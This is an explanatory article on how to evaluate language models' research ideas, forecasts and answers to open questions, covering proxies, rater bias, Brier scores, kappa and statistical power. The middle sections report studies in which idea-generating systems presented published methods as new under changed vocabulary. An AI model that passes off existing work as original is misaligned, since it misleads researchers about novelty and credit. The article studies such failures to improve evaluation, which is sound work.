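# Evaluating language-model research ideas, forecasts and answers to hard questions when no standard method exists

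## The three tasks and why they have no answer key

A language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes a reply to a request, called the prompt. Most tests of language models resemble school exams. The model answers questions with known answers, and its score is the share of its replies that match. People also ask models to propose a new study, predict where a research field is heading, or answer a question that specialists have argued over for decades, and no such exam covers these tasks. Researchers have tried many ways of grading these replies, from reading a handful of them to carrying out the proposed studies, but have not settled on a standard method.

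### The three tasks

*Research idea generation* means proposing a study that nobody has done. A typical prompt is "Propose a new way of prompting language models that makes them state fewer falsehoods, and describe the experiments that would test it." A grader can judge the written proposal or wait until someone has carried it out. A grader who judges the written proposal has no answer key because, as *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) notes, many plausible solutions exist and none is uniquely correct. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) warns that even the best experts find it difficult to judge the quality of an idea. Carrying out the proposal takes a great deal of skilled labour, and the results reflect the skill of whoever did the work as well as the merit of the idea.

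A *field forecast* is a statement about what a whole research field will study, find or achieve by some date. An example is an answer to the question "What will researchers on the safety of language models concentrate on over the next two years?" Nobody can grade the answer until the two years are up. Deciding then whether the forecast came true is a bigger problem than the delay, because a forecast of "more work on robustness" comes true almost whatever happens. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' forecasts with the machine-learning papers of the following months. They point out that a broad statement may match many papers while making few testable commitments. A grader can also make the opposite error and mark a forecast wrong because no paper matches it, when it may simply be early.

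A narrower question avoids most of this. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked models whether, by December 2025, a method would show that a kind of opioid compound strengthens the pain relief of morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. The answer was yes. But someone asking where a field is going usually wants more than a yes or no about one kind of compound.

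A *hard question* is one whose correct answer is unknown, disputed or very hard to check. One possible prompt is the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about probability: "Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, how probable should she think it is that the coin landed heads?" Some philosophers answer one half and others one third. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that one third is right, but invites readers who disagree to substitute another example of apparent knowledge. A grader from either camp who marked the final number would mostly be checking whether the model agrees with them.

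Other hard questions have a definite answer that nobody has found. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, where each had gone unanswered for at least two years despite having many readers. The subjects range from mathematics to the half-remembered plots of science-fiction novels. Because there are no correct answers to compare against, the automatic checks in *UQ* aim to rule out wrong answers, and people then review the answers that remain. Some mathematics questions are easy to grade even when they are extremely hard to answer. If a model writes its proof in the formal language of a proof-checking program such as Lean, the program can check every step.

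Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, but reasonable experts may disagree about a fuzzy one, such as working out what a paper implies. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith similarly sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they watch whether a number goes up, in ordinary science they use experiments and mathematics, and in what he calls conceptual research they have to rely on "just thinking about it", which has a much weaker record of reaching consensus. On this scheme, a research idea can begin as conceptual research and become ordinary science once somebody runs the experiment, but no experiment can settle the Sleeping Beauty problem.

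### What an established method would consist of

Evaluation that relies on judgement can still have a standard method. Such a method would have a task that everyone sets in the same way, a criterion for what counts as good, a procedure for applying it, a sample large enough to support the conclusion, and a known error, meaning how far a typical score is likely to be off. Essay marking, which schools have done for a long time, comes fairly close. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay markers, could compare the models' errors with the usual gap between two trained human raters because the public essay collections it used record both raters' marks.

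Research ideas have no agreed figure of that kind, and the other parts are missing too. When Si and colleagues planned their comparison of ideas from researchers and from a model, they found "no existing consensus on how to formulate the task of research ideation and evaluation", so they had to define the task, the proposal format and the review form themselves. A year later, in *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) still reported a lack of standardised metrics and benchmarks, which in their view leaves assessment vague and subjective.

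In place of a standard method, the field uses *proxies*, which are measurable things that stand in for what one wants to know, as citations stand in for scientific value. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) review these proxies and remark that different ones answer different questions. The table puts their list into plain words and adds two proxies based on published papers. One is closeness to later work, which Liu and colleagues use themselves. The other is citations, which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues discuss in their 2026 survey of the area, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*

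| What the evaluator measures | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| Scores for novelty, feasibility and similar qualities | Does the proposal look good on the page? |
| A prediction from a model that imitates peer reviewers | Would a conference be likely to accept it? |
| Support for its claims in the scientific literature | Is what it says about earlier work true? |
| Closeness to papers that appeared later | Did other researchers go the same way? |
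| Citations of the papers related to its steps | How influential is the work it resembles? |
| Results after someone carries it out | Did it work, in those hands? |

A proxy can be a poor measure of its target. AI Idea Bench, a benchmark from 2025, splits an idea into steps, finds published papers related to each step, and treats the citation impact of those papers as a sign that the idea is feasible. Zhang and colleagues object that a much-cited method may not apply to the step in question, and that steps which are each sound may not fit together. They found no check of these scores against anyone's judgement of feasibility. Scoring proposals by their closeness to later papers has a different weakness. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), which trains models on such a score, acknowledges that it rewards the mainstream and incremental directions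 that dominate leading conferences, and calls it a surrogate for research quality. A proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly, which is a problem when people want novelty.

Two proxies can also contradict each other. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same four papers on how language models answer questions about long documents, and each model proposed a study. A language model asked which proposal was better chose the same one regardless of the order in which it saw them. Scoring the proposals against a paper published later favoured the other one, but scoring them against a different later paper favoured the language model's choice. Wang and colleagues use this single case to introduce their own method, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. It does show that the answer to "which idea is better?" can depend on the evaluation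 procedure.

Sample sizes follow no common rule either. *Tree-of-Ideas* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 ideas from each system, five on each of six topics. Si and colleagues used 49 ideas in each group, Wang and colleagues used 200 from each model, and Liu and colleagues tested on 277 problems.

### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely repeated or independent measurements of the same output agree. *Validity* is how well a measurement captures the quality it is meant to capture. Counting the words in a research proposal is reliable because everyone gets the same number, but it has almost no validity as a measure of scientific value.

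A judge that always picks the first of two answers will give the same verdict every time it sees them in the same order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) uses this example to explain a result from tests of language models that compare answers. Two of the models agreed with themselves almost perfectly when comparisons were repeated, with a coefficient above 0.95 where 1 is perfect, but clearly favoured answers in one position. For one of the two, the first position's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

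Agreement between different judges is also a form of reliability, and it carries the same risk. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. A panel of those physicists might well have agreed closely when rating proposals to study it. Something similar could happen with *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions. Replacing loose scoring with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between different language models' scores from 0.35 to 0.82. *OpenBioRQ* defers the comparison with biomedical experts, so it is unknown whether the scores also moved closer to the experts' judgments.

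Repeated scoring does not fix a validity problem. If a judge marks every essay too harshly, the average of a hundred marks will be precise but still too low. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes testing validity by editing the text. A valid judge changes its verdict when a small edit alters the relevant quality and keeps it when an edit does not. A judge that only counts words fails both parts of this test. Reliability is still necessary, because a score that swings between 3 and 8 for the same proposal cannot be measuring anything about the proposal. Reliability is also easier to check than validity.

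### The Brier score

For one kind of forecast there is a widely accepted criterion. When a forecaster attaches a probability to an event that will clearly either happen or not, the *Brier score* is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

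Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q, so exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

Good forecasters do not necessarily get scores near zero. If ten events each have a 0.7 chance of happening and seven of them happen, a forecaster who knew the chances exactly and said 0.7 every time would average (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Saying 0.5 every time would average 0.25, which is only 0.04 worse.

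The formula requires a probability and a clear outcome, and prose about the future of a field usually includes neither. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, excludes such "non-scorable narrative commentary".

### An invented evaluation

Suppose an author wants to know which of two language models, A and B, is better at these three tasks. She writes ten prompts: four ask for research ideas, three for forecasts about a field and three for answers to hard questions. Each model replies once to each prompt. She reads the twenty outputs, each with the model's name above it, and marks each one "good" or "not good". She marks 7 of model A's 10 outputs "good" and 5 of model B's.

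Many informal comparisons of models look roughly like this. They aren't foolish, but nobody else could repeat them, because "good" is defined only in the author's head. A *rubric*, a set of written criteria that define what each score means, would help. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) has one for research ideas, with twelve checks, each scored from 1 to 5. One check lowers the score of a proposal that cites nonexistent literature. The scores stay separate because an overall score would hide which part of an idea failed. For example, a proposal can be well grounded in earlier work but only repeat an old experiment on new data.

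The names above the outputs can also bias the rating. If the author expects A to be better, she may read its replies more generously. In a *blind rating*, the rater does not know who or what produced the output. Removing the name may not be enough, since style can reveal the source or impress the reader by itself. *Ideation Arena* (2026) argues that existing evaluations often confuse fluent presentation with scientific value, and *LigBench* (2026) notes that language-model raters tend to favour ideas with more detailed descriptions. Si and colleagues had all their ideas rewritten in one style before reviewers saw them.

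The score of 7 out of 10 also needs a *baseline*, which is whatever an evaluator compares the output with, such as ideas that experts wrote for the same prompt. Models A and B serve as baselines for each other, so the author learns something about how they rank, but not whether a doctoral student would have scored 4 or 10. For forecasts with probabilities, answering 0.5 every time is a baseline that takes no effort.

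Reading twenty outputs takes an afternoon, but reading two thousand would take months, so many researchers use a *model judge*, a language model that scores or compares outputs. Wang and colleagues used a single model to obtain 2,400 verdicts on pairs of proposals. The author could do the same with her ten prompts, or with a thousand, but she would then need some evidence that the judge's standard for a good output matches hers.

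## What one reader can learn from a few outputs

Many people form opinions about what language models can do for research by trying a few prompts and reading fewer than twenty outputs. A sample that small is good evidence for some conclusions but very weak evidence for others.

### What a few outputs can establish

One output is enough to show that a model can produce something of that kind. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) examines a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which Si and colleagues had published as a sample of their idea-generating system's work. The proposal's method matched, step by step, a 2023 paper on measuring how uncertain a language model is. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appears in the proposal as a "resonance graph". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match. So the system could present a published method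 as new, even though it included a step meant to discard copies, but one proposal cannot show how often this happens.

The opposite claim, that a model has produced something new, is much harder to support by reading a few outputs, because it depends on everything other people have published. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) describes a researcher who asks a question, gets a fluent answer and writes it up, unaware that both were already known. The paper recommends searching the literature for the result and its close variants before claiming it.

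Reading also reveals kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for. In Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, four physicists read one-page project plans and explained why they thought a person or a model had written each one. Signs of a model included unrealistic timelines in round numbers, irrelevant tools and missing citations. The physicists' scores partly supported this, since the models' plans did worst on feasibility, timeline and risk (3.24 out of 5, against 3.46 to 3.77 on the other criteria). But the human-written plans also did worst there (3.31), so weak timelines aren't unique to models.

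It is harder for a reader to notice what is missing from a few outputs. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 26 models for hypotheses on questions taken from recent papers. Every model proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or relationship, less often than the papers' own authors did. Scientists rarely propose them either, so someone reading ten outputs would have no reason to notice their absence. A lack of variety is also hard to notice, because any one title could look original by itself. Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of model-written proposals with those of human-written papers on the same topics, and found that the models' titles were only 0.76 times as spread out in meaning.

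A third use of informal reading is to find criteria for a later study. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, started from the reasons that raters in earlier work had given for their scores. They dropped the most subjective ones, such as ease of understanding, and arrived at ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contradicts itself. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) used a preliminary study, in which experts read ideas for novelty, to inform its automatic novelty checker. The author's reasons for marking outputs "good" or "not good" might be useful to other people, even though the marks themselves are of little use to them.

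### Knowing the source

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured how much an author's name can change a judgement. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles, and had the model GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people chose which passage in a pair better matched the intended style. With no names shown, they chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. The figure was 47.8% with the correct names and 61.5% with the names swapped. The passages were the same throughout, so the names alone moved the result by 13.7 percentage points, enough to hide the small preference for GPT-4's versions that people showed when they saw no names.

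Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can also affect how they judge its reasoning. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, showed 505 people comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy. People who believed that a human had written the comments gave the fallacious ones 3.35 out of 5 for logical accuracy. Those who believed an AI had written them gave 2.53, and those who had no information about the author gave 2.40. Ratings of the sound comments hardly differed. People in the groups that gave higher ratings also finished faster, which suggests that they checked the arguments less carefully.

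Not every experiment finds such an effect. *Know Your Author* (2026) tested short fiction, using an analysis fixed in advance. Average ratings were 4.72 for stories with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences small enough to be chance. The effect therefore seems to depend on the material. All three experiments compared "human" with "AI", so they do not show how large the bias would be for the author, who knows which of two models wrote each reply and may have a favourite.

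Hiding the names doesn't stop readers from guessing who wrote a text. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) asked readers with machine-learning expertise whether a paper's summary was written by a person, by a model, or by a person with a model editing. They got 35 of 98 guesses right, about what chance would give. But their guesses were related to how clear and credible they found the summaries, so even a wrong guess about the source can bias a reader.

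### Choosing the prompts, the outputs and the comparison

People usually test a model on subjects they know, and the choice of subject affects the result. Bao and colleagues had 6,749 scientists rate ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Social scientists rated the ideas they received as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in biology, medicine or chemistry rated theirs. A sociologist and a biologist could therefore reach opposite opinions of the same model and both be right about their own fields. Taste also affects opinions, since the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own work, even though they found those ideas less novel.

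Showing only the best outputs can hide a large difference between models. Suppose that one in ten of model A's ideas is good and one in five of model B's, and that someone generates twenty ideas from each and shows only the best. If the ideas are independent, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, for A and 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%, for B. Model B produces good ideas twice as often, but the two ideas shown will usually look equally impressive.

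Selection also affects careful studies. Si and colleagues reported average novelty scores of 4.84 out of 10 for human ideas, 5.64 for the model's ideas and 5.81 when a person had picked among the model's ideas. The person's choice added little, but the system had already filtered its ideas heavily. For each topic it generated 4,000 ideas, removed near-duplicates, which left about 200, and ranked those in a tournament. Each human contributed only one idea, as the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* notes. This is a reasonable test of the whole system, but it shows little about the first idea a user would get from a chatbot. Akpinar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Köbis and Mossink in which people's ability to recognise AI work depended on whether they saw pre-selected or random outputs.

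Without a baseline, a reader can credit the model with an improvement that had another cause. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had 35 student teams write one-page research proposals and revise them a week later. The teams that worked with a model improved their proposals considerably, but the teams without one improved too, and human reviewers saw no significant difference in quality between the two groups. The comparison is rough, because both kinds of team worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases.

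Seeing even a second output can help. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people tended to trust a model's response whatever kind of explanation came with it, but they became more discriminating when they could compare several responses.

### Fluency, length and confidence

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues ran one of the clearer experiments on tone, using models that are now long out of date. They gave the models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or with authority. Paid online workers then marked factual errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The workers missed errors, and missed more when the reply sounded confident. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, but we can't tell from this figure alone whether confidence made replies seem better or better replies seemed more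 confident.

A bad impression of one quality can likewise lower the ratings of others. The researchers sometimes showed workers a reply to an unrelated prompt. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though the researchers had told them to judge the facts independently of the prompt.

Later work suggests that readers can learn little from a confident tone. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertive a model's answers sounded and an internal measure of the model's certainty. People still respond to expressed confidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), seeing a model's answer with its stated confidence substantially raised people's confidence in their own answers.

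Explanations have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that they made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, and ask fewer follow-up questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer related questions. When they could read the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

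Length is harder to separate from quality, since a longer answer often contains more. In *cosmosage* (2024), three raters compared two models' answers to 15 cosmology questions without knowing which model wrote which. All three agreed on 14. On the remaining question, one answer was short and accurate, and the other was longer and more complete but included an invented claim. A single case proves little, but a rule set in advance for weighing completeness against accuracy would have helped here.

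### Looking for copied methods

Many of the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of what they were reading. Specialists might do better, but they also find novelty hard to judge. Bao and colleagues warn that an idea can sound original because its phrasing is unfamiliar. Gupta and Pruthi tested how often unfamiliar phrasing hid an existing method.

Thirteen researchers who work on language technology were recruited to examine 50 model-written documents. Of these, 36 were new proposals in the researchers' own areas, generated with the system of Si and colleagues, and 14 were samples that earlier projects had published to show what their systems could do. The experts were told to presume copying, look for the source, and adopt this attitude: "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research."

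The experts scored each document from 1, for completely novel, to 5, for a method that corresponds one-to-one with one or two earlier papers. A 4 meant that a significant part of the method came from two or three earlier works. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 50 cases (24%). Including cases where they could not reach the authors, the total was 18 (36%). The experts judged only two documents completely original. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published samples, which people had presumably read with some care before releasing them.

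One of those five was the "resonance graph" proposal. The expert reviewers in the original study had not spotted its source. Gupta and Pruthi attribute this to the task, because those reviewers were rating novelty and feasibility and had no reason to look for a source. The two studies also used different people, so the difference in instructions may not explain all of it. But the explanation is plausible, since someone judging whether an idea seems new compares it with what they remember, and a change of vocabulary can be enough to keep them from recalling the source.

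In a further test, the researchers had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Two models recognised the copying about 89% of the time when they saw a proposal next to its source. When they had to find the source through an academic search engine, they succeeded in 51% and 69% of cases, so the difficult part was finding the right paper.

The 24% is not a general rate of copying. The experts knew the hypothesis and had instructions to support it, which may have made them too harsh. In four cases the source authors lowered the score by two points or more, and the confirmed figures reflect this. But the experts had limited time and may have missed some sources. The system ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Nobody searched human-written proposals with the same suspicion, so the result cannot show that models copy more than doctoral students do.

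An expert's opinion that an idea is new is weak evidence of novelty if the expert did not search for earlier work. It is more useful for a reader to ask which earlier paper is closest and what the idea adds to it, because anyone can check the answer.

### Thirty-two project plans in physics

The study by Liu and colleagues shows how much a careful small group can control. Experts wrote a title, a background paragraph and a goal for each of eight projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic turned these into a one-page plan, as did three models (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in versions from mid-2025). Each model had only one attempt per project, so nobody could pick the best reply. This produced eight human plans and 24 model plans, all in the same format.

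Four senior physicists scored the plans for clarity, suitability of the methods, planning of resources, and feasibility, without knowing who had written them. The human plans averaged 3.52 out of 5 and the models' plans 3.51. DeepSeek's scored highest, at 3.74, and ChatGPT's lowest, at 3.25. Two newer models that scored the same plans were biased toward the model-written ones, rating them about a point higher than the human ones.

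The blinding was incomplete. The physicists correctly identified the source of 79% of the models' plans and 72% of the human ones, even though a model had corrected the grammar of the human plans to make their style less revealing. They also had to guess the source of each plan before scoring it, so the guess could have influenced the score. All four physicists had co-written the study. These problems don't show that the result is wrong, but they make it less independent than the word "blind" suggests.

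The averages were nearly equal, but the results varied widely between projects. The physicists preferred the human plan in five of the eight. The models' largest lead was on a project about black holes and gravitational waves, where the human plan scored only 2.4. Across projects, the models' lead over the human plan had a correlation of −0.95 with the human plan's score. The correlation is this strong partly because the lead is the models' score minus the human score. If the models had scored exactly the same on every project, the correlation would have been −1. The safer conclusion is that the comparison depended heavily on how much effort each human had put in. Someone who tried only the gravitational-wave project would have thought that models plan research far better than people do.

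With only eight projects, the study could also have missed a real difference of several tenths of a point. The experts supplied every research idea, so the study tests planning, not idea generation. Full grant proposals or current models might give a different result. The findings of Liu and colleagues support a fairly narrow conclusion: in mid-2025, on a one-page task with a good idea already provided, four physicists did not on average prefer junior researchers' plans to chatbots' plans. Chen and colleagues found something similar for student proposals in machine learning, but in that study the models helped people rather than working alone.

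### Making a reading checkable

Comments on outputs can become evidence that others can test. Social scientists do this with interviews through *qualitative coding*, in which readers attach labels, called codes, to passages or whole texts. The definitions go into a written codebook. For the author's twenty outputs, one entry might be:

The mark for *untraceable claim* is "yes" if the reply states a specific finding, number or quotation without a source that a reader could look up. Facts found in any introductory textbook don't count.

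Two people then each apply the codebook without discussing the outputs. One person is not enough, as the physicists' comments show. Liu and colleagues report that one reviewer would often take a feature of a plan as a sign of a human author while another took the same feature as a sign of a model. In Akpinar and colleagues' study of paper summaries, a model coded the readers' comments and a single researcher did all the human checking. That saves labour, but no one can tell whether a second person would have seen the same themes.

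Suppose the author and a colleague code the twenty outputs for untraceable claims, with these results:

| | Colleague: yes | Colleague: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Author: yes** | 6 | 3 |
| **Author: no** | 2 | 9 |

They agree on 15 of 20 outputs, or 0.75. But two people who marked at random would also agree sometimes. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person says "yes". The author said "yes" to 9 of 20 outputs (0.45) and her colleague to 8 (0.40). By chance, both would say "yes" 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18 of the time and both "no" 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 of the time, so pₑ is 0.51. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49, about halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). The sensible next step is to discuss the five disagreements, rewrite the definition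 and try it on outputs that neither of them has coded.

Kappa can mislead when a code is rare. For example, a second code might mark invented references. If both coders say "no" to 18 of 20 outputs, and each says "yes" to one that the other marked "no", they agree 90% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. That is fair in one sense, because the coders never agreed that an output contained an invented reference. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.89 for the same marks. Hosking and colleagues used AC1 and reported 0.94 for whether a reply refused the request but only 0.64 for factual errors, which take more work to check. Because the choice of measure can change the result this much, it is best to publish the table of counts as well.

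The last requirement is to publish all the outputs, including the dull ones and every reply from repeated runs of a prompt, along with the prompts, model versions and dates. Gupta and Pruthi released their proposals with the experts' scores and explanations, so anyone who doubts a score of 5 can compare the proposal with the paper it supposedly copies.

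## How many queries a conclusion needs

In the invented evaluation, model A gave 7 good outputs out of 10 and model B gave 5. Even if the author marked every output correctly, B might have scored higher than A on ten other prompts. She can calculate how much scores vary from one set of prompts to another, which depends largely on the number of prompts.

### Seven good outputs against five

The author wants to know model A's true rate, meaning the share of its outputs that she would mark "good" across all the prompts she could have written. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. For a share of successes, one good method is the Wilson interval:

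[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 10, the interval is (0.892 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 40% to 89%. Model B's 5 out of 10 gives 24% to 76%.

The intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't settle whether the models differ. *Fisher's exact test* compares them directly. It takes the total of 12 good outputs among 20 as given and considers every way that chance could have divided them between the models. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability of an even split is

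C(10, 6) × C(10, 6) / C(20, 12) = 0.35

Every other split is at least as uneven as 7 to 5, so if the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur with probability 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. This probability is the *p-value*, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant when it is below 0.05. With model A at 7, the difference would be significant only if model B had scored 1 or 0.

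A p-value of 0.65 does not show that the models are equally good, because the study had little chance of finding a difference. The probability that a study detects a real difference of a given size is its *power*. If the true rates were 70% and 50%, Fisher's test with ten prompts per model would detect the difference only about 5% of the time. A common target is 80%, and the number of prompts per model that reaches it is roughly

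n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. For 0.7 and 0.5 the result is 3.72 / 0.04, or about 93. Fisher's test is cautious and would need about ten more. Where no formula fits, a researcher can simulate the planned study many times and count how often it finds the difference, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) did for machine translation.

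### Giving both models the same prompts

Fisher's test treats the two sets of outputs as unrelated, but the author gave both models the same ten prompts. A *paired* test takes this into account. Suppose both models did well on four prompts, A alone on three, B alone on one, and neither on two. *McNemar's test* ignores the six prompts where the models got the same mark. If the models were equally good, each of the other four would be equally likely to favor either model, and a split of 3 to 1 or more uneven would have a probability of 0.625. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a less cautious version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.375 here. Scores of 7 and 5 give a mid-p value between 0.25 and 0.51 however the marks fell across the ten prompts, so a paired test couldn't give this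 study a statistically significant result.

Pairing helps more in planning a larger one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, with one reply per prompt, reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance, across prompts, of A's mark minus B's. Suppose A alone succeeds on 25% of prompts and B alone on 5%. Then V is 0.25 + 0.05 − 0.2² = 0.26, and the study needs about 51 prompts. If the models' successes were unrelated, the figures would be 35% and 15%, V would be 0.46, and it would need about 90. The saving comes entirely from the models finding the same prompts hard.

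### The unit of analysis

Now suppose the author has 60 outputs and asks four people to rate each one. She has 240 ratings, but not 240 independent pieces of evidence, because four people reading the same weak proposal will tend to give it low marks. The *unit of analysis* is whatever the calculation counts as one independent observation. The *design effect*, a formula from survey research, shows how much is lost by treating every rating as independent:

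design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of ratings per output and r is the correlation between ratings of the same output. With m = 4 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 240 ratings give about as much information about the average as 240 / 1.9 = 126 independent ratings. The more closely raters agree, the less each extra rating of the same output adds. Even with unlimited raters, these 60 outputs could not give more information than 60 / 0.3 = 200 independent ratings. Spreading the same 240 ratings over 120 outputs, two for each, would be equivalent to about 185 independent ratings.

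A simple safeguard is to average the four ratings of each output and analyse the 60 averages. If the 60 outputs came from only ten prompts, they are also grouped by prompt, and a conclusion about new prompts rests on ten observations. In a study where researchers carried out 43 research ideas, whether some findings were significant depended on the unit of analysis.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the design effect on real evaluations. One evaluation used school mathematics problems generated from templates, so problems from the same template might differ only in their names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between draws of problems. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and a 95% interval that ignored the templates contained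 the true score only about half the time.

The correlation varies greatly with the kind of material. It was 0.74 for variants of one template but only 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. Qiu estimated it from a small pilot sample and could then predict fairly well how much the spread would grow. The pilot had to cover several sources, because a single source gives no information about how much sources differ. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, resampling the data by project produced intervals that never contained the true score. An author who takes all her research prompts from one narrow topic has the same problem.

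### Forecasting questions

The same arithmetic applies to Brier scores. Two models answer the same questions, and the author takes the difference between their scores on each one. Assume that these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. This is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a measured value. Detecting a true mean difference of 0.02 with 80% power then takes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 440 questions

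and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,760. Halving the difference always quadruples the number. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, arrive at a similar figure for a forecaster competing with prediction-market prices: about 350 questions to detect an advantage of 0.02, and four times as many for 0.01.

A standard deviation of 0.15 seems reasonable for forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by about 15 percentage points. If two forecasters give probabilities p and q, the difference between their Brier scores changes by 2|p − q| depending on the outcome. A quantity with two possible values has a standard deviation of at most half the distance between them, which here is |p − q|. MacKay (2025) uses this bound in *Who has the best probabilities?* to separate luck from skill. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1 over 100 questions, luck alone gives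 their average score difference a standard deviation of up to 0.01, so a gap below about 0.02 is weak evidence of a difference in skill.

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) compared models' forecasts on 202 questions before and after the models exchanged views, using a different score, log loss. The standard deviation of the change in log loss ranged from 0.117 to 0.308 across four set-ups. The number of questions needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so detecting the same change would take about seven times as many questions in the noisiest set-up as in the quietest.

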